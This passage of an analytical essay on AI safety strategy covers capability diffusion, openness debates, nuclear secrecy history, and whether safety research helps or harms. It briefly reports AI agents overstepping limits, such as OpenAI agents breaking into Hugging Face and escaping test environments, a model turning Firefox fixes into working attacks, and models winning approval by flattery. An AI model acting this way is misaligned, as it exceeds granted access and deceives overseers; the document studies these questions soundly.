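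Copying helps make up for this, but probably not enough. Developers use most of their computing power on experiments, and even a copier has to run some to find out which details matter. The leader also keeps advancing while the copier trains its model. Large companies read the small ones' papers and hire their staff, so they gain from diffusion too. Distillation is the most useful shortcut. Epoch guesses that it can cut the computing power a copier needs severalfold, but not tenfold.

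Training a model on a stronger model's answers works less well when the model being trained is small. DeepSeek trained a series of smaller models on answers from its R1 model. The smallest still scored 83.9% on a set of maths problems, compared with R1's 97.3%, but on graduate-level science questions it scored 33.8% to R1's 71.5%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

A shortage of chips limits who can train a frontier model much more than it limits who can run one after somebody publishes it. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier systems within a year. Someone who wants to strip the safeguards from a model as capable as the previous year's best may therefore not need a data centre.

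The cost of training a model to a given level of ability is also falling, though estimates of how fast vary widely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in two years on the central estimate, and about $4 million or $30 million at the ends of the range.

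Estimates of the price of using a model differ even more. A 2025 analysis by Epoch found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates a factor of only five to ten. AISI's tests show a similar spread. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, one open-weight model cost about 40% as much as the closed model it matched, while another cost about 2% as much. These are advertised prices, which depend on profit margins and discounts as well as technology, and a cheap model that matches an expensive one on a benchmark may be worse at other tasks.

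Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better methods let more people reach an old level of ability and also let the richest developers reach a new one. A careless developer with little money will therefore usually get a dangerous ability later than the leaders do, though one with a great deal of money may be among the leaders.

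### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders hoped that sharing the technology widely would make AI safer. Altman said in an interview that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, and that many AIs could stop the occasional bad actor. Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander criticized this plan in his Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?*

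He imagined a group in the 1920s that fears one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. Its physicists design a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, but that destroys half the planet if the builder makes a small mistake. The group posts the instructions to every household, and the world ends within a week.

Alexander worried less about Dr. Evil, the villain Altman's interviewer had asked about, than about Dr. Amoral, who means no harm but wants to finish first. Dr. Good is willing to spend years testing his AI, so he would lose any fair race. His best hope is that the most talented researchers join him because they understand the danger. Publishing his work as he goes would remove that advantage and let "the most careless person in the world" set the pace, because Dr. Amoral could download the unfinished design and switch it on.

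Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because then the main danger would be one group using it to dominate everyone else. His objection depended on a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from modest to superhuman ability within weeks or months. He also said little about the supercomputer that Dr. Amoral would need.

On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, sent Musk a link to the essay and asked for his counter-arguments (Internal Tech Emails has the version with Hassabis's name). Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied. He wrote that if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" with a huge amount of computing power to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open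 as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment.

OpenAI (2024) made this exchange public while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk. Sutskever was answering Alexander's essay. The post's footnotes contain the emails, and in the transcription by sdan (2024) his reply begins "The article is concerned with a hard takeoff scenario". The post's main text quotes only his conclusion and Musk's reply, "Yup", so the conclusion looks like a general statement of policy. Records of a developer reading a particular safety argument, restating it fairly and drawing a conclusion from it are rare. Sutskever also added the condition about hardware that Alexander had skipped.

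It is harder to tell whether the essay changed anything. In November 2015, a month before it appeared, Altman had already proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to share less. In 2018 Musk forwarded an email warning that if OpenAI couldn't compete with Google but kept publishing, it would be helping Google "for free". When OpenAI withheld the technical details of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both competition and safety. It still publishes the weights of some models. In August 2025 it released an open-weight model two days before GPT-5, which scores nine points higher on Epoch's index.

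Nick Bostrom, whose work Alexander had drawn on, treated the question more systematically in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He distinguished openness about code and scientific results from openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals. He expected most effects of openness to be good in the short term, since more people can use and improve the technology. But when advanced AI is close to being built, sharing code and science would narrow the gap between competitors, and the leader might be overtaken if it used any safety method that slowed it down. This is the problem of a small Δ in the race model. He thought sharing safety techniques and goals looked good in both the short and the long term.

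Bostrom's distinction is helpful but difficult to apply. A developer would have to know when advanced AI is close, and some work is about both safety and capability. Openness also makes it harder for one group to take control of everything, a benefit that grows as the technology gets more powerful.

### Szilard's secret

Nuclear physicists had a similar argument in 1939. Experiments in Berlin had just shown that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more than one new neutron, it could start a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb possible. He was afraid that Germany would build one first, so he asked physicists in other countries to keep their results secret.

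Spencer Weart tells the story in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976). Enrico Fermi, who was doing related experiments at Columbia University, disliked Szilard's proposal to withhold results but went along with it. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot's team had announced in March that splitting uranium releases neutrons. In April they told Szilard's group that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about similar work. On 22 April they published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per split. The estimate was too high, but it made a chain reaction look plausible, and within days physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg had written to the German government.

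Szilard had more success a year later. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. In 1940, measurements at Columbia showed that very pure graphite would work, and Szilard pressed Fermi not to publish this. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe also tested graphite, but his samples seemed to absorb too many neutrons, probably because they contained impurities. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which came from a single plant in occupied Norway.

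Nobody knows how much the secret mattered. Some historians think German officials realised purer graphite might work but decided it would cost too much. The project was also short of money and staff. Still, one unpublished measurement could plausibly have helped keep Germany from building a working reactor.

Secrecy failed in 1939 because several laboratories were weeks away from the same result, so a single refusal to keep quiet was enough to defeat it. The graphite measurement was easier to protect because fewer people knew about it, they had a wartime reason to keep quiet, and a competent rival could get the answer wrong. Much of today's AI research is probably closer to the first case, because the leading developers are working on the same problems, and others matched o1 within months. The details of a particular training run may be easier to keep secret, as the graphite measurement was.

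Withholding research can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies later obtained the design, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was largely a copy of it.

### Whether safety knowledge travels as fast

Diffusion is more worrying if developers copy a powerful model without copying its precautions. The nonprofit SaferAI examined a similar gap between capability and precautions when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading American models on hacking and biology tasks, but refused none of the dangerous ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused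 so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

This is one model and one kind of precaution, and a model that refuses harmful requests may still be unsafe to leave in charge of something. Closed models have weaknesses too, and the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards of two of them. But there are several reasons to expect precautions to spread more slowly than abilities.

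Much of what makes a closed model safer is outside the model, in filters, monitoring and staff who respond to misuse, and a rival can't download these. A rival also has less reason to copy them than to copy the model's capabilities, because customers notice that a model is bad at programming much sooner than they notice a missing precaution against a rare disaster. Safety work also often has to be repeated for each new system. If a rival copied the original developer's tests and found that its own model failed them, it would still have to work out why.

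Safety knowledge can also reach less careful developers. Developers publish safety research more willingly than their best training methods because they lose less by sharing it. Mistral, a French developer, has released a small open-weight filter that other developers can attach to their models. A precaution can also spread quickly if it improves the product, as learning from human feedback did. But a careless developer will mostly adopt the precautions that benefit it commercially, even if all the others are free to read.

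### Using the delay

Some people think trying to stop diffusion is mostly wasted effort. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University who used to sit on OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that once a frontier developer develops a dangerous ability, falling costs will eventually put it within reach of almost everyone. Controls strict enough to prevent this would have to cover more and more people and ordinary computers. She prefers to treat the time before an ability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer" in which governments and companies should prepare. They might prepare for biological misuse by improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders and the detection of outbreaks, and for hacking by repairing old software.

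AISI similarly calls its four to seven months "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. There is some evidence that spreading the technology helps defenders too, since Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

How long a buffer needs to be depends on how quickly defenders can act. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Even a prompt fix can help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had used security fixes for the Firefox browser to work out how to attack it. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

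Toner's argument is strongest for misuse by people, where the damage comes from separate attacks and better defences can stop many of them. It is weaker if the danger is an AGI that its developer can't control. A hospital that repairs its software is safer from criminals, but may be no safer from a system much more capable than any its defenders have. The careful developers' own AI systems might be good enough by then to help, which would make even a few months valuable.

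A buffer is also shorter if nobody outside the leading company knows it has started. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before announcing it. During that time, a spy or departing employee can tell a rival about it, while the people who run hospitals and water systems have no reason to prepare.

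## Whether safety theory written in advance helps

In the 2000s, safety theorists were trying to prepare for dangerous AGI before anyone had built it or knew what it would look like. Critics objected that their theory would come too late, that it wouldn't fit the systems people eventually built, and even that good safety work could make a catastrophe more likely. Nearly twenty years later, there is some evidence on each objection.

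### Finishing too late

The 2008 essay that Shane Legg commented on is partly about how safety theory stopped its author, Yudkowsky, from writing code. In late 2002, he concluded that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have been lethal, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything. He also noticed that he had made careful arguments for going ahead at full speed. He decided to tell people he wasn't ready to build an AGI, which he says loses a researcher in the field a lot of status. Theory had made a would-be careless developer careful, but it had also more or less stopped him from competing to build AGI.

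Legg thought this would happen to anyone who put safety first. Yudkowsky had one small group among many around the world, and it was trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Legg also doubted that anyone could work out how to make an AGI safe without a concrete design, because they would probably miss something important.

Yudkowsky replied that safety is part of the design: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." A company can add a password screen to a finished program without changing the rest. An off switch is harder to add to an agent, because whether the agent lets people use it depends on how it chooses all its actions. The chess robot's ten-point penalty, for example, covered only one of the ways it could avoid being switched off. If Yudkowsky is right, a developer who leaves safety until the end may have to start again.

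Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, told Legg that beating your rivals is pointless unless you can offer a better outcome than they would. Legg thought that might not be hard. Most AI researchers he had talked to about AGI safety considered the idea nuts, and he would prefer a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never thought about the problem. Nesov partly agreed, saying he would use a design with a known 1% chance of working if disaster was otherwise 99.9% likely. But he wanted to know how anyone would arrive at the 1%, since it is easy to mistake hope for an estimate.

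Legg's forecast about the race has held up well so far. Every leading developer, including his company DeepMind (now part of Google), has built very capable systems without first working out how to make an AGI safe. In 2008 he planned to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, using whatever theory anyone had finished by then. Working at a leading company gives him a chance to do that, unlike an outside theorist, but also exposes him to commercial pressures. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies, complains in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that DeepMind merged with another Google laboratory to do research it could commercialise.

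The evidence on Yudkowsky's reply is more mixed. Developers now do much of their safety training after a model has acquired most of its abilities, so safety can be added later, at least to today's models. But people can easily undo that training in an open-weight model, which suggests that it changes the model only superficially.

A safety theory can also help if someone other than its inventor builds AGI first, provided that developer is willing to use it. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader called Kingreaper pointed out that if a theorist is finishing a safety theory just as someone else completes an AGI, they might be able to combine the two. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted that the big breakthroughs would come from theory alone, but he thought people who had studied safety deeply would be well placed to advise whoever made them.

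### A 10% chance of complete safety

By 2013, some people who took the danger seriously thought that Yudkowsky's institute was too ambitious. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala summarised its plan as developing a perfect theory and then using it to build a safe AGI before anyone else built an unsafe one. They expected a team willing to use messy, imperfect methods to finish first. They also pointed out that a proof of safety might be wrong, and that engineers would have to compromise even when implementing a correct theory.

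Fox and Sotala preferred a strategy with a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety to one with a 10% chance of achieving 100% safety, but they wanted people to pursue both. If "40% safety" means a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, the first strategy has a 16% chance of success (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 10% for the second. If the two strategies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 24% (1 − 0.9 × 0.84).

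Yudkowsky answered that he had seen many ideas whose inventors thought they had a 40% chance of working, but which he knew had no chance. He thought people overlook how failures accumulate when an AI repeatedly rewrites itself, with some small chance each time that its goals will change for the worse. If each rewrite carries an independent risk p, the chance that the goals survive n rewrites is (1 − p)^n.

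| Risk per change | After 100 changes | After 10,000 changes | After a billion changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 90% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 99% | practically 0% |
| One in a billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 37% |

To have a 40% chance of surviving a billion changes, the AI would need a risk per change of less than about one in 1.1 billion. A developer who had tested a million changes without a failure would still know almost nothing about whether the AI met that standard.

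The calculation depends on the risks being independent. Suppose instead that the whole method has a 60% chance of being unsound, but never fails if it is sound. The goals then have a 40% chance of surviving, whether the AI changes itself once or a billion times. Yudkowsky wanted to get closer to this second case. Computer chips are highly predictable, so he thought an AI might be able to check each change with something as exact as a proof, instead of taking a small new risk each time.

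But this relies heavily on the proof. In the discussion, a research assistant in cryptography, a field where proofs of security are routine, recalled a theorem in a major journal that turned out to be false. Other experts had reviewed it, but nobody noticed the mistake until a student tried to implement it. This supports Legg's suspicion that people who work without a concrete system will miss things.

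Another participant suggested several layers of defence, so that no single error would be fatal. If an AI has a 10% chance of getting past each of three independent layers, it has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three. Someone else objected that a mind much cleverer than ours would find a weakness common to all of them. Both could be right, since layers are more likely to fail independently in an accident than when an intelligent system is trying to get past them.

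Yudkowsky accepted that such defences could be useful as alarms, but he thought an alarm should make people abandon the approach that set it off. He expected them instead to fix the immediate fault, announce that the AI was back on track and continue. OpenAI did something like this when it restarted training after its 11-day pause. LeCun would presumably regard the same events as ordinary engineering. The two views differ on whether an escape from a test environment indicates a fault in the environment or in the agent.

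Developers have mostly followed Fox and Sotala's advice so far, putting imperfect safeguards on imperfect systems. Yudkowsky's arithmetic doesn't apply to today's models in its original form, because no AI has yet rewritten itself a billion times, but it does apply to anything people repeat often enough. If a company's agents do a million tasks, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ending in a break-in, the chance of at least one break-in is about 63%.

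### The bomb squad

A theory could also arrive in time but address the wrong problem. In a 2011 phone call with Tallinn and Amodei, Karnofsky said that the Singularity Institute's work seemed like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn replied that he felt like someone with a terminal illness looking for a cure, and he compared the work to defusing a bomb. He said that even if this was not the ideal time to build the tools, doing nothing would be much worse.

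Amodei thought the comparison assumed too much. There might be no bomb, or it might look nothing like what they expected, in which case trying to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky compared the situation to having a bomb, nobody present who knew anything about bombs, and a bomb squad that might or might not be on its way. He thought people in that position probably couldn't think of anything that would help the squad, and had other important problems to work on. He also thought people would later have much better tools for studying intelligence, and could use them to redo the institute's work very quickly.

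Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) developed this into a long public critique. He imagined that the institute had written what it believed to be a safe utility function (a formula for scoring outcomes, with the AI aiming for the highest score), and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for it. He still put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90% if anyone switched the AI on, because complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and learn from the results.

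He also gave a probability of over 90% that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. In ordinary software, programmers often can't separate intelligence from helpfulness. For example, they judged whether Apple's assistant Siri was intelligent by whether it was helpful. Developers might therefore end up with a friendly AGI simply by trying to build a useful one.

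Finally, Karnofsky doubted that the theory would reach the right people. A programmer who released an AGI to gain power quickly would already be ignoring the ordinary advice to test it first, and would be unlikely to delay the project to apply a difficult theory of safety. He thought physical and computer security would do more to stop such a person.

### What deep learning changed

The companies now in the lead use deep learning. They adjust billions of numbers inside a large neural network until it predicts its training data well, then train it further to behave as they want. They don't write down a utility function and prove things about it. The institute had hoped to produce a refined theory of rational decision and a formal description of human values. No leading developer has built a model around either, so Karnofsky was largely right that the work would not fit the systems developers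 built.

But Karnofsky's own picture of AGI didn't fit language models very well either. He told Tallinn that people would probably have to understand and formalise intelligence before they could build it, and that trial and error would require a perfect simulation of the world. Language models learn a great deal by trial and error from text and human feedback, and their developers understand only parts of what the models have learned. This makes a system's reasoning harder to check than Karnofsky expected. In his Google Maps example, anyone could inspect the program's predictions.

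Amodei was right that a big technology company might change how people thought about intelligent systems. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the type of network behind today's language models. Tallinn's guess that the important ideas would come from neuroscientists, start-ups or possibly Google was reasonable.

Some early warnings still applied after the technology changed because they did not depend on how an AI works inside. One is that a system will pursue whatever its training rewards, even when its developers meant something else. Developers now reward answers that people approve of, and a model can win approval by being persuasive or flattering as well as by being right. Another comes from Tallinn, who asked Karnofsky what would stop an AI from taking over more computers to answer a very hard question. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were working on seemingly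 impossible tasks, roughly the circumstances Tallinn had identified fifteen years earlier, although he was asking about a question-answering machine.

Karnofsky's idea that a useful AI will turn out friendly has held up moderately well. A model trained to be helpful usually understands ambiguous requests better than early safety theorists feared, without a formal theory of human values. But a useful model can still be unsafe in other ways. GLM-5.2, for example, refused none of SaferAI's dangerous requests.

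In December 2020 MIRI itself said that the main research effort it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, because neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope in it to keep it as their priority. In January 2024 it announced that it would focus on policy and public communication, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI still believed it had been working on the right problem. Its explanation is closer to Legg's objection than to Karnofsky's.

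Karnofsky and Amodei both now work at Anthropic, and Amodei wants a slowdown partly to give alignment research more time. This doesn't necessarily mean either was wrong about 2011. They compared early safety work to a bomb squad that couldn't see the bomb, and they may think it now can. But the general warnings were available even then, and they have held up much better than the detailed solutions.

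### If only careful developers listen

The claim that safety work increases the danger sounds perverse, but people who are very worried about AI have argued for it in several ways. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) starts from four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster.
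2. Cautious companies improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones, because of their higher safety standards.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without much more political pressure, cautious companies will adopt more of the safety measures that researchers propose.

Suppose researchers show that developers need a new safeguard. The cautious companies adopt it and slow down, while the reckless ones ignore it and pull ahead. Investors move their money to the leaders, whose better models also help them build the next ones. Soon the cautious companies have little influence. If the safety research had been weaker, they would have stayed close enough to the front for a lucky breakthrough to put them ahead.

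This can happen, but only if the new safeguard slows the careful company a lot compared with how much it reduces the risk. In the earlier example, a careful company with a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a reckless one with a 50% chance were equally likely to win, so the overall risk was 35%. If safety research cuts the careful company's risk to 10% but also slows it down, the overall risk rises only if its chance of winning falls from 50% to below 37.5%. If the research cuts its risk only to 18%, the overall risk rises if its chance of winning falls below about 47%.

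Much therefore depends on the kind of research. In the race model, a study showing that developers need another month of tests would increase the handicap that safety imposes, while a study showing how to do the same tests in a day would reduce it. A careful company could use the time it saved to catch up.

The evidence for the premises is mixed. Chinese developers have remained only months behind American ones since 2023, partly by copying them, so a lead doesn't always grow. That could change if AI systems do more of the research. Caution has done Anthropic some harm. The same essay cites the company's designation as a supply chain risk during a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which kept federal contractors from using its products. But Anthropic is still among the leaders, and OpenAI's pauses show that carelessness can also slow a company.

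The third premise is nearly true by definition, although people as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares would see little difference between the companies.

The premise about adoption is the most plausible of the four, and it is close to what Karnofsky said about reckless programmers in 2012. Still, the worst developers might adopt enough cheap measures to end up safer than before, as the essay acknowledges. The essay recommends spending more on advocacy so that governments make the reckless companies adopt the same safeguards. It doesn't ask researchers to stop, and it recommends against cutting research if possible.

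### When safety work helps to sell AI

Another worry is that some safety work makes AI more useful, so careful and careless developers alike will adopt it. A cleaning robot that sometimes injures children is hard to sell. If a safety researcher fixes that fault, the manufacturer will sell more robots and have more money to build a more capable one. The fix may not prevent dangers that appear only in that more capable robot.

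The main real example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose which of two answers from a model they prefer. A second network learns to predict these choices, and the developer trains the original model to give answers that the second network scores highly. Researchers concerned about alignment helped develop the method, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, which started a boom in AI investment.

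Paul Christiano worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023), though he does not think progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He argued that RLHF made little difference to companies' income at that time, since training a model to imitate good human answers worked nearly as well.

A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this very hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success, and estimated that ChatGPT alone had sped up AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, mostly thanks to RLHF. Another commenter replied that someone else would have done the work anyway. This commenter credited the researcher John Schulman's team with building ChatGPT, and argued that Schulman would have turned to language models regardless and would probably have used RLHF or something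 equally good.

If that is right, the safety researchers are responsible only for how much earlier their version arrived than the one that would have taken its place. Suppose that they brought AGI forward by six months and that each five years of alignment research halves the risk of disaster. Losing six months would raise a 30% risk to about 32%. The lessons of RLHF would have to reduce the risk by about two percentage points to make up for this. This seems achievable, but the figures are invented and nobody has measured either effect.

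Ellen's broader complaint is that safety researchers at the leading companies help turn research into products, give their colleagues ideas for new capabilities, and make their employers look responsible to recruits, politicians and customers. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and lists some of these jobs, replied under Ellen's post that working there can be the best step for some of its readers, even in a role unrelated to safety. Another reply was that if a worried researcher turns the job down, someone less worried will take it, so the company will still look responsible and fewer people inside it will object.

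This complaint applies less to work done long before the systems exist, because such work rarely improves anything a company can sell today. Companies are therefore unlikely to pay for it, so researchers who do it are probably adding something that wouldn't otherwise exist. It could still backfire later if it supplied the last thing a nearly finished AGI needed to be reliable enough to release, without making it safe.

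### Solving the problems people can see

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) generalizes this argument. Some safety problems are "legible", meaning that company leaders and officials can see and understand them, so they probably won't release an AI until those problems are solved. Other problems are obscure or easy to overlook, and leaders may go ahead without knowing that they exist. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, which leaves less time to solve the others. Dai therefore thinks that working on highly legible problems may do little good, or even harm.

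Suppose a company's AI has a visible flaw and a hidden flaw, each with an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster. If researchers fix the visible flaw now, the company releases the AI with a 20% risk from the hidden flaw. If they leave it alone, the company waits two years until somebody else fixes it. By then, other researchers have reduced the risk from the hidden flaw to 5%, so the total risk at release is 5% instead of 20%.

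But the company might not wait. If it releases the AI with both flaws, the risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%, and fixing the visible flaw would have been well worth doing. With these numbers, leaving the visible flaw alone is better only if the company is more than about 52% likely to wait.

Several people who replied to Dai doubted that companies would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon's contract with xAI came about a week after Grok's Hitler episode, which everybody could see. The pauses of 2026 are better evidence for Dai's argument, because OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down over visible problems. But those pauses were short, and the argument depends on companies waiting long enough for someone to make real progress on the hidden problems.

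The line between visible and hidden problems is also less sharp than the example suggests. One reply noted that working on a half-understood problem often helps other people see it. Dai attributes to Christiano the related defence that researchers sometimes have to solve an easy, visible problem to learn the skills for a more obscure one. Another commenter on Dai's post complained that solutions to visible problems often make hidden ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. A model that has learned to please people may be harder to catch when it misbehaves.

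Dai still sees value in safety research, because he thinks getting leaders to see a hidden problem is almost as good as solving it. Omohundro was arguably trying to do this in 2008 with his chess robot, and a theorist doesn't need a finished AGI to do it. But it can be very hard. Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists the hidden problems he has worked on, including how difficult it is to win an AI race while being careful. He wrote that it was hard not to feel some hopelessness about making all of them clear to the people who matter.

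### The climber who is bound to fall

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make the most radical argument against safety work in *AI Safety*. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she would break a few bones if she fell now but might die if she fell from higher up.

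They apply the same reasoning to AI, defining a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. They assume that a failure will eventually happen, that it will probably be worse if AI is more powerful when it happens, and that safety measures delay it until AI is more powerful. If people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, they shouldn't adopt the measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, for example, because sterilised instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

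The assumption that a failure will certainly happen is the easiest to question. If the chance of failure is 10% every year, it is 88% over twenty years and approaches certainty after that. But if safety improves and the chance halves each year from 10%, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving like this, because it depends on fallible people and institutions and gets harder to perfect, while causing damage requires no precision. They are probably right that the chance won't keep halving for ever, but a risk that stays low for centuries is still very different from the climber's.

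They also rely heavily on what people would do after an early failure. Withholding the chalk helps only if a low fall persuades the climber to stop or change her approach, or if she can't get much higher without it. GLM-5.2 shows that AI developers can build more capable systems without much safety work, so withholding that work would help only if an early failure changed what people do.

Suppose a safety measure would prevent a failure that kills 10,000 people, and that a second failure will kill 10 million unless something prevents it. Let q be the chance that the smaller failure would frighten people into preventing the larger one. Let r be the chance that the safety measure prevents the larger one too. Without the measure, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 + (1 − q) × 10 million. With it, the expected number is (1 − r) × 10 million. The measure saves lives on average unless q is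 greater than r by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

If safety measures can never prevent the larger disaster, r is zero and even a tiny q is enough to justify withholding them, so it matters a great deal whether failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town and then a city, and nobody can save the town or the city. They agree that people should still save the village, even though the first successful attack will then be a bigger one. But they reply that AI is less predictable, and that losing the village might lead the town to improve its defences. The chance of that improvement is q in the calculation above.

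There is little evidence about the size of q. The break-in at Hugging Face, which killed nobody, did not prevent another escape at OpenAI two months later. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would presumably have a much larger effect, although governments might also respond by racing to control the technology themselves. LeCun's hopes for AI depend on developers learning from small failures, so he too must believe q is fairly large. Unlike Cappelen and colleagues, he also expects safeguards to improve along with the systems, which would make r large as well.

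The comparison between q and r is least favourable to measures that prevent only small failures, such as a patch that hides a fault until the system is more powerful. AGI safety theory mostly concerns large failures. If it works at all, it raises r without anyone having to let 10,000 people die in the hope that others will learn from their deaths.

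## What developers have read and put into practice

A theory can prevent a disaster only if developers use it. To use it, a developer has to hear of the idea, believe it, be able to apply it to its own systems, and accept the drawbacks of doing so. Among the companies that received Omohundro's paper in the earlier example, the warehouse firm had not learned of its idea, the robotics lab did not believe it, and the assistant company would not accept the drawbacks.

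Losses compound across the four steps. If 70% of the developers who reach each step get past it, only 24% end up using the idea (0.7⁴). If every developer had heard of the idea, 34% would use it, so publicity alone wouldn't be enough.

### Who has heard of the theory

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated how well they knew several ideas, from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

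| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (giving AI the goals people would have if they were wiser) | 77% | 8% |

In Field's study, 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though the abstract incorrectly gives this as the share who had heard of it. Another 16% or so knew a little about it. The remaining 63% knew next to nothing about the argument, which had been in print since 2008, although some of them had come across the term.

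Ordinary specialisation may partly explain this. In the same survey, 43% said they had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the standard practice of choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on its training data. People can also accept an argument without knowing its name. About half the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what Omohundro claimed.

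The survey shows much less about the people who build frontier systems. Fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, and they could have been at any kind of company.

An older survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found that machine-learning researchers were moderately familiar with AI safety on average. But it described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A researcher who works on making image recognition more reliable could accurately report knowing a lot about safety in this sense without ever having thought about off switches.

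### Whether hearing leads to believing

In Field's survey, people who knew safety theory were more worried about AI. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

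This may be true, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

Field also tried to change respondents' minds. Each read one of four passages, chosen at random. One was by Stuart Russell, and another was a news article that didn't mention AGI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got beyond this part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the results suggest that a short passage will rarely be enough to persuade a sceptical developer.

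AI Impacts, a research project that has polled AI researchers since 2016, asked about the danger itself in a much larger survey. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the latest round, with answers collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the project invited everyone it could reach by email who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals, almost 20,000 addresses in all. About 10% replied.

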